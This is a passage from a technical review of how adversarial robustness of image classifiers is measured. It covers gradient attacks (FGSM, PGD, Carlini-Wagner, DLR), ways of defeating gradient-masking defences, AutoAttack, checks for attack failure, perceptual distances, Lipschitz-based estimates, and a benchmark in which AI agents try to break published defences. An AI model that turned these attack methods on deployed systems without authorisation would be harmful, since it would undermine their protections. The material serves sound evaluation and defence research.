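The researchers then tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at a budget of 0.4. On the 100 automatic examples at that budget, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On the hand-edited digits, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof behind the certificate correctly guarantees that the network's answer stays the same, but this is robustness only where the right answer stays the same too. Better training towards the same goal would not help, because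 a network with 100% robust accuracy at 0.4 would keep the original label on all of these images.

Networks that resisted ordinary attacks better tended to do worse on invariance-based examples. On the ℓ0 examples that had changed the label people gave, an undefended network agreed with people 80% of the time, and one designed to resist ℓ0 changes agreed 38% of the time. Networks adversarially trained at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 did worse than undefended ones on invariance-based examples at 0.3 and above, although adversarial training gives little protection against ordinary attacks beyond its own budget. Rotating and shifting the digits during training reduced the problem but did not remove it.

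Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image task on which networks could withstand such large changes. They expected the same conflict on other tasks once networks became robust enough.

### How many of a network's failures do people share?

Four years later, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found signs of it on CIFAR-10 at the usual budget of 8/255. They trained a network that kept 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, a record at the time, and examined all 2,629 test images it failed on. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked images and rated their confidence as low or high. An image counted as valid if two of the four gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence.

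By this rule, 727 images were invalid, or about 7% of the whole test set. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, often because the image now clearly showed something else. The rest showed no clear object.

If people would have labelled the remaining 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%. The researchers also fitted curves to the results of many training runs and extrapolated them to unlimited data of perfect quality, where robust accuracy also levelled off near 90%. The match is suggestive, but the human figure comes from three colleagues, and the curves come from a single family of architectures. The 90.46% figure also isn't people's robust accuracy, because the attack was aimed at the network. An attack tailored to each person's weaknesses would presumably lower their accuracy further.

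Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing invalid images from the benchmark, which raises their network's score to 79.49% and the human average to 96.46%. But a fixed list of invalid images would be hard to apply to other networks, because attacking a different network produces different images. They also cite earlier evidence that images made to fool robust networks are more likely to fool people. If so, the best networks lose the most points to invalid images. The study examined only the network's failures, so it could not detect cases among the 7,371 apparent successes where the network may have kept its answer when it should have changed it.

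A perfect score may still be possible in principle, because the closest differently labelled images in CIFAR-10 are far enough apart that they do not force any classifier to fail at 8/255. But a network with 100% robust accuracy would have to answer "horse" for some images in which people no longer see a horse, so 100% is the wrong target. Nobody has established the right target, which depends on the dataset, the budget and probably the network under attack. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports a similar problem with a different type of defence, where successful attacks within 8/255 "not infrequently" affected human perception in the same way.

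### Distances that follow human perception

People can notice a change and still read the image correctly, and recent studies differ on how often people notice. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people identified more than 80% of altered images at 8/255 and a majority at 4/255. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers compared pairs of face images and did no better than chance at 4/255.

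Even at a fixed budget, some types of attack are easier to notice than others. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), ten people each looked at 40 images from four attacks, all with a budget of 16 steps. They flagged 84% of the images from one attack and about 30% from each of two others. These figures are only relative, because the researchers told participants that exactly half the images were altered and asked them to pick 20, when in fact all of them were.

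One response is to replace the norm with a measure closer to human perception, such as SSIM. Sharif and colleagues found that SSIM can give low scores to images of the same subject and high scores to images of different subjects. On a scale where 1 means identical, the rotated horse scored only 0.36 against its original, while a portrait scored 0.95 against a version with another actor's face.

Wasserstein distance measures the work needed to turn one image into another by moving brightness between pixels, where work is the amount moved times how far it travels. It suits small shifts because moving a white dot by ten pixels gives ten times the distance of moving it by one, whereas every ℓp norm gives the same value for both moves. In its basic form, it only compares images with the same total brightness, so a change in lighting needs separate treatment. A small Wasserstein distance also doesn't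 guarantee that the label stays the same, because closing the top of a handwritten 4 to make a 9 takes very little ink.

A third option is to let a neural network measure the distance. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, used a measure called LPIPS. It feeds both images into an image classifier, records the activity of the units in several layers, rescales these values and joins them into one long list, φ(x). The distance is the ordinary ℓ2 distance between the two lists:

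d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂

To check LPIPS against human judgement, the researchers showed people an original and an altered image for one second each and asked whether the two were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers, covering seven attacks at three strengths each. The average LPIPS distance of an attack correlated at 0.94 with the share of "different" answers. Because this correlation compares averages, LPIPS could still be badly wrong about individual images.

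Laidlaw and colleagues then trained networks against changes within an LPIPS budget. They tested them on 100 ImageNet classes with five attacks not used in training: ℓ∞, ℓ2, JPEG compression, warping and recolouring. The best network classified 32.5% of images correctly under all five, compared with 12.3% for a network trained against ℓ2 changes and 0.5% for one trained against ℓ∞ changes. It was less accurate than the ℓ∞ network on unchanged images (72.6% against 81.7%) and under the ℓ∞ attack alone (45.0% against 55.7%). The strongest attack within the LPIPS budget reduced its accuracy to 2.4%.

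The main objection to learned distances is that they are neural networks, so an attacker can fool them too. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann et al., 2025) tests distances based on CLIP, which learns from images and their captions, and DINO, which learns from images alone. The task was to decide which of two images people would find more similar to a third. One CLIP version was right 85.1% of the time, but altering the third image by at most 4/255 reduced this to zero. DINO fell from 90.2% to 1.1%. If a tester sets the budget with such a distance, an attack could exploit its errors so that an obvious change counts as a small one.

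Adversarial training helped considerably. The CLIP version matched people better and was harder to fool, reaching 91.0% on unaltered images and 79.1% under attack. However, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues used an ℓ∞ budget both to train and to test the improved distances, so the evidence that these distances could replace norms depends partly on a norm.

Tramèr and colleagues also prove that building a distance aligned with human labels is as hard as solving the recognition task perfectly. They call a distance aligned if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. With such a distance, one labelled example per class would be enough to label every image correctly, because the nearest example to any new image would always belong to the same class. Robustness tests only need a safe region around each test image, so approximate distances could still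 be useful.

### Attacks the network has not met

Another approach replaces a single distance with a varied set of attacks that the defender may not train against. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) introduced such a benchmark, ImageNet-UA, in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. They found that more ℓ∞ training can reduce robustness to other attacks. Raising the training budget from 8 to 32 steps increased the score against ℓ∞ attacks from 82.6 to 88.1 but lowered the average score against six other attacks from 42.2 to 31.8.

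Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues later expanded the benchmark under the same title to nineteen attacks. The main score is the average accuracy under eight of them. One attack overlays a wood grain, another warps the image, and Kaleidoscope covers it with coloured polygons. For each attack, the attacker searches for the most harmful settings within a limit, such as the colours of the polygons. A human study checked that the images keep their meaning at the strength used for the main score.

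The last column of the table recalculates that average without Kaleidoscope.

| Network | Accuracy under ℓ∞ attack, 4/255 | Average over eight attacks | Average without Kaleidoscope |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-large, no adversarial training | 15.3% | 27.7% | 25.1% |
| ViT-base, trained against ℓ∞ | 57.1% | 25.8% | 28.3% |
| ConvNeXt-base, trained against ℓ∞ | 58.0% | 22.3% | 25.2% |
| ResNet-50, trained against ℓ2 | 34.1% | 13.9% | 15.8% |
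| ResNet-50, trained against ℓ∞ | 38.9% | 10.0% | 11.3% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 0.0% | 1.6% | 1.8% |

DINOv2 comes first on the main score despite its poor result under the ℓ∞ attack, and Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that robustness to unforeseen attacks is a distinct property. The property is clearly distinct, but DINOv2's lead depends on Kaleidoscope. Without that attack, it falls behind ViT-base and is roughly level with ConvNeXt-base. The choice of attacks can therefore determine which network ranks first, just as the choice of norm can. Results for the three networks that share the ResNet-50 architecture also show that norm-based training has some wider benefit. Training against ℓ∞ changes raised the average from 1.6% to 10.0%, and training against ℓ2 changes raised it to 13.9%.

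### The case for keeping norms

Norms have practical advantages over these alternatives. Anyone can check whether a change is within an ℓ∞ budget by subtracting one image from the other. The allowed region is simple enough for mathematical proofs, and it stays the same when someone retrains a perceptual network or adds an attack to a benchmark.

Any robust network should at least keep its right answers when the pixels change too little for people to notice. A network that fails to do so isn't robust under any sensible definition. Laidlaw and colleagues describe the usual ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes as almost entirely contained in the larger set of imperceptible changes. In their experiments, nearly every image that was vulnerable to the ℓ2 attack was also vulnerable to the perceptual attack.

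This defence works only for budgets small enough to preserve the label. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the invalid images probably matter little when one network scores 40% and another 60%, but they could determine which of two networks near 90% scores higher. The defence also supports only a minimum requirement, because a network can meet it and still process images very differently from people.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, showed this with four ImageNet networks trained at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. They used an image generator to search for pictures that two of the networks labeled differently, for example one as a lion and the other as a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each of the 1,008 images. A person's choice matched the majority of the other nine about 86% of the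 time. The four networks agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the images made to target them.

Two networks that always disagree must average exactly 50% on a choice between two labels, so the design guaranteed the low average. The experiment could still have found one network that agreed with people much more often than the others, but it did not. Another 17 RobustBench networks, which were not used to make the images, provide a fairer comparison. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher accuracy under attack showed no sign of agreeing with people more, although a modest link could easily go undetected in a sample of 17 highly ranked networks. Reznik and colleagues do not consider this a failure of norm-based robustness, because they did not restrict their images to the small regions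 around natural photographs that the training covers.

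## How strong must an attack be before its result can be trusted?

A failed search counts as robustness, so a poor attack can make a network look more robust than it is, but never less. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker needs only one way past a defence, while a defender has to show that there is none. How much a score can overstate robustness depends on how the attack searches.

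### Following the gradient

Most attacks use gradients. A gradient lists, for each input value, how fast some quantity would rise if that value rose slightly. Training also uses gradients, but to change the network's weights, whereas an attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the image.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step. Let g be the gradient of the network's margin, which is the score of the right label minus the score of its strongest rival. The network is wrong once the margin drops below zero. For an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the step is

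δ = −ε · sign(g)

Under an ℓ∞ budget, FGSM moves each value with a nonzero gradient by the full ε in the direction that lowers the margin. For an ℓ2 budget, the step is −ε · g/‖g‖₂, where g is the gradient of the margin. If the network were linear, these steps would lower the margin as much as the budget allows, by ε times the dual norm of g. Suppose an image with four values has a margin of 0.3 and a gradient of (2, −1, 0.5, 0), and the budget is 0.1 in ℓ∞. FGSM changes the image by (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0), and the predicted drop is 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.35, which is enough to change the answer.

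The prediction is reliable only close to the original image, because a deep network's gradient changes as the image changes. Huang and colleagues studied 42 image encoders and compared the predicted drop with the actual one in 39,172 cases. The actual drop was no larger than predicted in 93% of them.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each one. In ℓ∞, it repeats

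xₖ₊₁ = P( xₖ + η · sign(∇L(xₖ)) )

where L is the loss, the quantity the attack tries to increase, and η is the step size. P stands for projection, which returns the image to the allowed region. Any value more than ε from its original goes back to exactly ε away, and any value below 0 or above 1 goes back to that limit. Testers often run PGD from several random starting points, because one search may settle on a poor solution that another would avoid.

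### What the attack tries to increase

The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the right label. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, show how this choice can ruin an attack. If z_y is the score of the right label and zᵢ and pᵢ are the scores and probabilities of the others, the gradient of the loss is

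−(1 − p) · ∇z_y + Σ pᵢ · ∇zᵢ

As p approaches 1, all the factors in front of the score gradients approach zero. A network that gives the right label a score of 5 and the only other label a score of 2 assigns the right label a probability of about 95%. Multiplying all its scores by 100 would not change any of its answers, but the wrong label's probability would be about e⁻³⁰⁰, which rounds to zero at the usual computer precision. The gradient is then exactly zero and PGD stays where it is. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defence whose gradients were almost all zero for this reason. Dividing its scores by a constant was enough for the same attack to estimate its robustness much more accurately.

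Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had proposed an objective in 2017 that uses the scores directly:

CW = max(zᵢ) − z_y, with the maximum taken over the wrong labels

This is the margin with its sign reversed, so it is positive exactly when the network is wrong. Its gradient does not fade as the network becomes more confident. In its original form, the Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest harmful change by minimizing

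‖δ‖₂² + c · max(−CW, 0)

The first term keeps the change small, and the second penalizes a correct answer. The attacker tries several values of c, which sets the balance between the two terms, and keeps the smallest change that produces a wrong answer.

The CW objective still depends on the scale of the scores, so extreme scaling could cause trouble for it too. Croce and Hein therefore divide it by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores and call the result the difference of logits ratio (DLR). For scores of 5, 2 and 1, the DLR is −3/4, and multiplying all three scores by 100 doesn't change it.

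On 43 networks built to resist ℓ∞ changes, the version of PGD that most often did best left an average accuracy of 54.84% with the cross-entropy objective, 50.42% with CW and 50.47% with DLR. Changing only the objective therefore lowered average accuracy by more than four points. CW and DLR were about equally effective on average, but on individual networks CW was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

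### How many steps are enough?

The number of attack steps can greatly change the result. Huang and colleagues attacked ViT-B/16, a widely used image encoder, with PGD at an ℓ2 budget of 0.25. The model still classified 60.2% of the images correctly after 10 steps, but only 8.2% after 200 and 5.9% after 500.

Each percentage is the share of images for which the right label still scored higher than one particular wrong label after the attack. The researchers used ImageNet photographs from 100 classes that the encoder classified correctly, and for each image they chose the wrong label with the highest score before the attack. An image can pass this test and still be misclassified as something else, so these percentages are not ordinary robust accuracies. Each figure combines ten searches, five with steps of a quarter of the budget and five with steps of a tenth. Ten of the smaller steps cover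 at most ε, half the width of the allowed region, so some of the short searches could not have reached the far side.

Other encoders hardly changed. DINO ViT-S/16 lost only 2.0 points between 10 and 200 steps, while 17 of the 42 encoders lost at least 20. The score after 10 steps did not predict the later loss (rank correlation −0.006). Stopping at 10 steps would also have misranked two models in a check that counted any misclassification and used a different version of PGD. After 10 steps, ConvNeXt-Small kept 55.5% of its correct answers and ResNet-18 kept 39.8%, but after 100 steps they kept 28.0% and 38.1%.

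The extra damage done by ten steps compared with one, relative to the drop predicted from the gradient, did predict the collapse. Its rank correlation with the later loss was 0.81. If a tester could run the long attack on only 11 encoders, choosing them by this measure would include 11 of the 17 fragile ones, while choosing those with the highest early scores would include 5. This is useful because 200 steps took about 19 times as much computing time as 10.

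None of the 42 encoders had been adversarially trained. Huang and colleagues also tested four that had, and their measured robustness did not fall when the attack was increased from 10 to 200 steps. The perturbation budget was small, about a twelfth of the usual ℓ2 budget for ImageNet, so this does not show that ten steps are enough for adversarially trained networks in general.

Extra steps help only if the rest of the attack works. Croce and Hein found that with most fixed step sizes, PGD's loss levels off after a few steps, so they consider the number of steps a misleading measure of the attack's strength. Athalye and colleagues object to the opposite practice of limiting the attacker's computing time. A network is not more robust just because finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one.

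### When the gradient is useless

Under gradient masking, an attack may fail even with unlimited steps. Thermometer encoding, a defence from 2018, replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Its inventors designed an attack for this encoding and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the defence combined with adversarial training, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 (about 8/255).

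Athalye and colleagues got around the encoding with backward pass differentiable approximation. They kept the real encoding when computing the network's answer but replaced it with a smooth ramp when computing the gradient. Accuracy fell to 30%, compared with about 50% for adversarial training without the encoding, so the defence had made the network less robust.

A different problem arises when a defence runs an image through a long chain of computations before classifying it, because the gradient can shrink to nothing or grow without limit. PixelDefend, for example, repeatedly adjusts the image to make it look more like the training data. Since the adjusted image stays close to the original, Athalye and colleagues computed gradients as if the adjustments left it unchanged. Their attack reduced PixelDefend's accuracy to 9%, from the 46% originally reported at the same budget.

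Masking often leaves traces in the results. Athalye and colleagues list five:

- A one-step attack does better than a multi-step attack.
- An attack without access to gradients does better than one with access.
- An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some images.
- Random changes fool the network where a gradient attack does not.
- Raising the budget does not make the attack more successful.

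The thermometer defence had shown one of these signs from the start. Adversarial examples made for a different network had reduced its accuracy to 67%, while the attack with full access reduced it only to 80%. An attacker with full access could have used those same examples, so accuracy under that attack should have been no higher than 67%.

### Defences that use chance

Some defences use randomness, so the gradient changes from one run to the next. Stochastic activation pruning, for example, switches off some of the network's units at random. Its inventors tested it with a one-step attack that used a single random draw. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten draws at every step, a method called expectation over transformation, and reduced the defence's accuracy to zero at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031.

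Repeated sampling also matters when scoring the result, because a randomized network may classify the same altered image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Suppose it is right half the time on such images. Its expected score on them is 50% if each image is run once, 0.1% if a single error in ten runs counts as a successful attack, and 99.9% if all ten runs must be wrong.

Athalye and colleagues also applied the last rule, which favours the defence most. The pruned network still scored below 10%. Another defence, which randomly resizes each image and adds a border, fell from 32.8% to zero under the same rule. Its inventors had considered it computationally impossible to attack so many random choices. The choice of rule made little difference in these two cases, but it could change the result of a closer comparison.

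### Seven of nine, and then thirteen more

These defences were among the nine accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that were claimed without proof to be robust against attackers with full access. Athalye and colleagues examined all nine. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The other two were forms of adversarial training, and the researchers could not lower their reported accuracy.

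Many of the original tests used standard attacks that ignored how the defence worked. Athalye and colleagues argued that every new defence needs an adaptive attack, designed after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of it, and restricted only by the threat model. If the inventors then change the defence, they have to attack it again.

In 2019, Carlini and colleagues turned such advice into guidelines and a checklist for testing defences. The guidelines recommend, among other things, testing at several budgets and adapting the attack to the defence. In 2020, however, Tramèr and colleagues re-examined thirteen defences published since the guidelines and found that all thirteen were less robust than claimed. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, say that researchers mostly neglected the guidelines because they are hard to apply. Croce and Hein found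 that evaluations could be wrong even when researchers tried to follow them.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that later work had shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective. Neither this total nor the thirteen gives a failure rate, because researchers choose which defences to try to break. The seven of nine comes closer to a rate because the nine were almost all the defences of their kind at one conference, but the sample is small and dates from 2018.

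### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein responded to these failures with AutoAttack, a test with no settings for the user to choose. Two of its four parts use Auto-PGD, which starts with a step size of twice the budget. At fixed checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving. After each halving, it continues from the best image found so far.

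| Part | How it searches | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 100 steps that adjust their own size | A badly chosen step size |
| Auto-PGD with DLR | The same, aimed at each of nine wrong labels in turn | Scores scaled so that the cross-entropy gradient vanishes |
| FAB | Looks for the smallest change that reaches each of nine wrong labels | Failures common to attacks that raise a loss within a fixed budget |
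| Square Attack | Tries up to 5,000 random changes to square patches, without gradients | Gradient masking |

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it, so accuracy under the combined attacks can be much lower than under any one of them. For example, if one attack fools the network on half the images and another fools it on the other half, accuracy is 50% under each attack alone but 0% under the two combined.

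Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test more than 50 networks from 35 papers. It gave a lower accuracy than the original paper in all but two cases, and by more than ten points for 13 networks. They recommended it as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack. An attack with fixed settings cannot adapt to a defence that its designers did not foresee. RobustBench therefore lists each network's best known accuracy next to its AutoAttack result, as *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes.

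### Checking an attack for faults

Pintor and colleagues look for faults in an attack before trusting its result, as programmers do with software. They describe six ways a gradient attack can fail, and for each failure they provide an automatic check that detects it and suggest a fix.

| Failure | What sets off the alarm | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero or its computation fails | Use a smooth approximation |
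| Noisy gradient | The loss varies by 10% or more between the image and points very close to it | Average over random samples |
| Lost success | An earlier step fooled the network, but the final image does not | Keep the best image |
| Unfinished search | The loss was still improving by 1% or more over the last ten steps | Adjust the step size or add steps |
| Part of the defence left out | The image fools a simplified copy but not the real network | Attack the whole defence |
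| Search stuck | The attack fails even with an unlimited budget | Change the objective |

The lost successes came from a programming error. In the four most popular software libraries for such attacks, PGD returned the last image it reached, even if an earlier one had already fooled the network.

Pintor and colleagues then repaired the attacks on seven defences and compared them with Auto-PGD. The table shows accuracy on 100 test images.

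| Defence | Original attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Detector of altered images | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
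| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

Distillation trains the network to be so confident that the cross-entropy gradient becomes unusable, while DLR still works. Against the detector, cross-entropy works but DLR gets stuck, which supports AutoAttack's use of both. For three defences, however, neither version was nearly as effective as the repaired attack. k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the strongest signals in each layer, makes the gradient so noisy that Pintor and colleagues averaged it over 2,000 nearby points. The comparison leaves out FAB and Square Attack, so the full AutoAttack might have done better.

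They also tested six newer defences with Auto-PGD, and the alarm for a stuck search went off for every one, on two to ten of the ten images checked. They call all six evaluations unreliable, which is a stronger conclusion than the alarm supports. A search with an unlimited budget can get stuck far from the original image without having missed an adversarial example within 8/255, and they did not produce a repaired attack that lowered any of the six scores. The alarm is a good reason to look further, especially for the one defence that kept 90% accuracy and set it off on all ten images.

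### Optimal compared with what?

AttackBench, a benchmark that Cinà and colleagues published in 2025, rates the attacks themselves. Scionis and colleagues, who build on it, explain its score, the attack optimality index. For each image, AttackBench takes the smallest harmful change that any attack in its pool has found. The robustness curve built from these changes is the "attack frontier", and an attack scores higher the closer its own curve is to the frontier:

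index = (a·ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (a·ε₀ − area under the frontier)

Here a is the network's clean accuracy, and ε₀ is the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. Both areas cover budgets from zero to ε₀.

Suppose a network classifies three images correctly. Attack A finds harmful changes of sizes 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05, and attack B finds 0.02, 0.02 and 0.05. The frontier consists of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05. A and B each score 86%, though together they match the frontier. Adding attack C, which finds 0.01, 0.01 and 0.02, moves the frontier down to C's values. A's score then drops to 50% and B's to zero, although neither attack has changed.

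An index of 100% therefore means that no other attack in the pool did better. If every attack in the pool shares a weakness, such as relying on gradients, the frontier has it too. The attacks may then all score well on a network that masks its gradients. The index is still useful for choosing between attacks and dropping those that add nothing. Scionis and colleagues used it to decide how to divide a limited number of passes through the network among several attacks.

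### How well does the standard attack hold up?

The ensembles they built this way are a recent test of AutoAttack. They chose the attacks using 17 networks and tested them on 13 others. At the usual ℓ∞ budgets, AutoAttack was stronger by an average of 0.2 points, and the two methods agreed to within one point on all 30 networks. Both use forms of Auto-PGD, so they could miss the same adversarial examples, but the other attacks in the new ensembles search quite differently.

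In ℓ2, the new ensembles lowered accuracy on the 13 networks by 1.5 points on average and by up to 4.8. The table shows some of the results at the usual budgets. Labels starting with C refer to CIFAR-10 networks, and those starting with I refer to ImageNet networks.

| Network | Trained against | ℓ2 accuracy, AutoAttack | ℓ2 accuracy, new ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| C11 | ℓ2 | 77.1% | 77.1% |
| C13 | ℓ2 | 73.3% | 73.3% |
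| C19 | ℓ∞ | 71.1% | 70.3% |
| C6 | ℓ∞ | 64.2% | 62.7% |
| I9 | ℓ∞ | 31.6% | 27.4% |
| I3 | ℓ∞ | 20.3% | 15.5% |

The extra computing time does not explain the difference. The full ensemble makes 12,000 passes through the network and AutoAttack makes at most about 7,600, but a version of the ensemble limited to 4,000 passes already reduced I3 to 16.8%.

The large drops all occur when a network is attacked in a norm it was not trained for. None of the 13 networks had been trained against ℓ2 changes alone. Four of the 17 networks used to build the ensembles had, and on those four the two methods differed by at most 0.1 points. RobustBench ranks networks only in their training norm, so these results give little reason to doubt its ℓ2 leaderboard. They matter more for comparisons across norms, but even there the order of the ten ImageNet networks stayed the same, except that two networks 0.2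 points apart swapped places.

Current attacks are thus unlikely to change AutoAttack's figures much for networks with ordinary adversarial training, tested in the norm they were trained on. The evidence does not extend to defences that hide or randomize their gradients. Scionis and colleagues say their ensembles cannot test these faithfully, because every attack in their pool uses gradients. Testing such a defence still requires someone to study how it works and design an attack for it.

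### AI agents as attackers

An AI agent might be able to do that work. In AutoAdvExBench, an agent receives the code of a defence and 1,000 images, and must alter the images to fool the network within a set ℓ∞ budget. The agent succeeds if the network's accuracy on the altered images falls below half its accuracy on the originals. The benchmark has 51 defences in their original research code and 24 from a self-study course, rewritten to be easy to analyse.

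Of the models that Carlini, Rando and colleagues tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on the research code, breaking 11 of 51 defences (about 21%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on the course exercises, breaking 18 of 24 (75%), but it broke only about 13% of the defences in the research code.

The agents worked in stages, which shows where they got stuck. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 defences to run in the required form and computed gradients for 22. Its one-step attack worked on 13 and its multi-step attack on 11. Much of the difficulty was ordinary software trouble. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, an older programming library, mostly because the models kept calling functions that this version does not have. But in the last stage, which tested the skill that matters most for adaptive attacks, the agent never found the right fix when a defence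 masked its gradients so that the attack's steps made no progress.

These results are for models from early 2025. Coding agents have improved greatly since then, so the scores probably understate what agents can do at the end of 2026. A higher score would still need careful interpretation because the benchmark is generous. It counts a defence as broken if an attack reduces accuracy from 90% to 44%, even if the true robust accuracy is zero. Models may also have seen published attacks on some of the defences in training, though giving the agents those papers did not help much in 2025.

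Agents are well suited to finding overstated claims of robustness because anyone can check a successful attack without trusting or understanding the agent that produced it. A failed attack by an agent is as ambiguous as any other failed attack, since the model may be robust or the attack may be too weak.

### When to stop

It is reasonable to stop testing when stronger attacks no longer lower the score. This plateau is some evidence that the score is near its true value, particularly if the attacks search in different ways. But the score can also level off because all the attacks share the same fault. For example, defensive distillation kept 99% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, and more steps would not have changed that because the gradient had vanished. Changing the objective to DLR reduced the accuracy to zero.

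Diagnostic checks find only the faults that someone has thought to check for. Pintor and colleagues warn that even when none of their checks detects a problem, a stronger attack may still lower the score. They compare this to software testing, which can find bugs but cannot show that none remain. The undetected error can be large even in an ordinary case. Tjeng and colleagues' exact verification showed that PGD's score for one of their handwritten-digit networks was almost ten points too high.

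## Can robustness be measured without attacking the network?

An attack alone does not show how much it overestimates a network's robustness, so some researchers have tried to derive robustness from the network itself. Some compute a score that estimates the distance to the nearest adversarial example, while others use a program that tries to prove there is none within the perturbation budget. Estimates work on large networks but can be too high or too low. A correct proof cannot overstate robustness, but it takes a lot of computation and covers less than people often assume.

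### How fast can the margin fall?

For a linear classifier, the distance to the decision boundary is the margin divided by the dual norm of the weights. A deep network has no single set of weights to divide by, but similar reasoning works if there is a limit to how fast its margin can change. A function h has Lipschitz constant L if

|h(x) − h(y)| ≤ L · ‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y

For a smooth function, the smallest such L is the largest dual norm of its gradient anywhere. Let h be the right label's score minus the score of one rival. If h is 0.3 at some image and its L is 6, no change smaller than 0.3/6 = 0.05 can bring h to zero. The smallest such ratio over all rival labels is a lower bound on the minimal perturbation for any attack.

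L is hard to find. A simple method computes a constant for each layer and multiplies these constants together. If each of three layers can at most double the distance between two inputs, the whole network can increase it by a factor of at most 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) point out in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that this bound is valid but often very loose.

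Using the product means assuming that every layer stretches the same direction the most. Suppose the first layer doubles one value and halves another, the second does the reverse, and the third repeats the first. Together they double one value and halve the other, so the true constant in ℓ2 is 2, but the product is 8. For an image with a margin of 4, the product guarantees safety against perturbations up to size 0.5, while the true constant guarantees it up to 2. The gap grows with depth. Twenty such alternating layers cancel out, so their true constant is 1, but the product is more than a million.

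A tighter approach is to measure the network's steepness only near the image, because its steepness elsewhere does not matter. The local Lipschitz constant is the largest gradient norm within some distance R of the image, and the resulting guarantee extends no further than R. But finding that maximum is hard, because it requires searching a region with thousands of dimensions.

### Estimating the steepest point from samples

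Weng and colleagues replaced this search with a statistical estimate. Their score, CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness), works as follows:

1. Choose a rival label and compute the margin at the original image.
2. Pick 1,024 random points within distance R, compute the gradient of the margin at each, and keep the largest dual norm.
3. Repeat this 500 times, which gives 500 maxima.
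4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima and take its upper limit as the local Lipschitz constant.
5. Divide the margin by this constant. If the result is larger than R, use R instead.
6. Repeat for every rival label and report the smallest result.

The fourth step uses extreme value theory, which hydrologists also use to estimate the worst possible flood from yearly maxima. If the distribution of the maxima settles into a stable form as the samples grow, it must belong to one of three families. Weng and colleagues chose the reverse Weibull family because it has a finite upper limit. They use the fitted distribution to extrapolate to a gradient steeper than any of the 512,000 they sampled.

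The table compares average ℓ2 distances from CLEVER and the Carlini-Wagner attack for eight small networks. The attack looks for the smallest change to an input that makes the network misclassify it. "Bounded units" are units whose output cannot exceed a fixed value.

| Network | MNIST, attack | MNIST, CLEVER | CIFAR-10, attack | CIFAR-10, CLEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 1.113 | 0.819 | 0.253 | 0.219 |
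| Convolutional | 1.500 | 0.721 | 0.195 | 0.072 |
| Convolutional, distilled | 1.548 | 0.865 | 0.285 | 0.130 |
| Convolutional, bounded units | 1.337 | 0.833 | 0.159 | 0.045 |

The CLEVER score is below the attack's distance in every case, as a lower bound should be. The two rankings agree only partly. The plain convolutional network for MNIST ranks second by the attack's distance but last by CLEVER, and the top two networks on CIFAR-10 swap places. We can't tell from the table which ranking is right, because the attack's distances may be too large.

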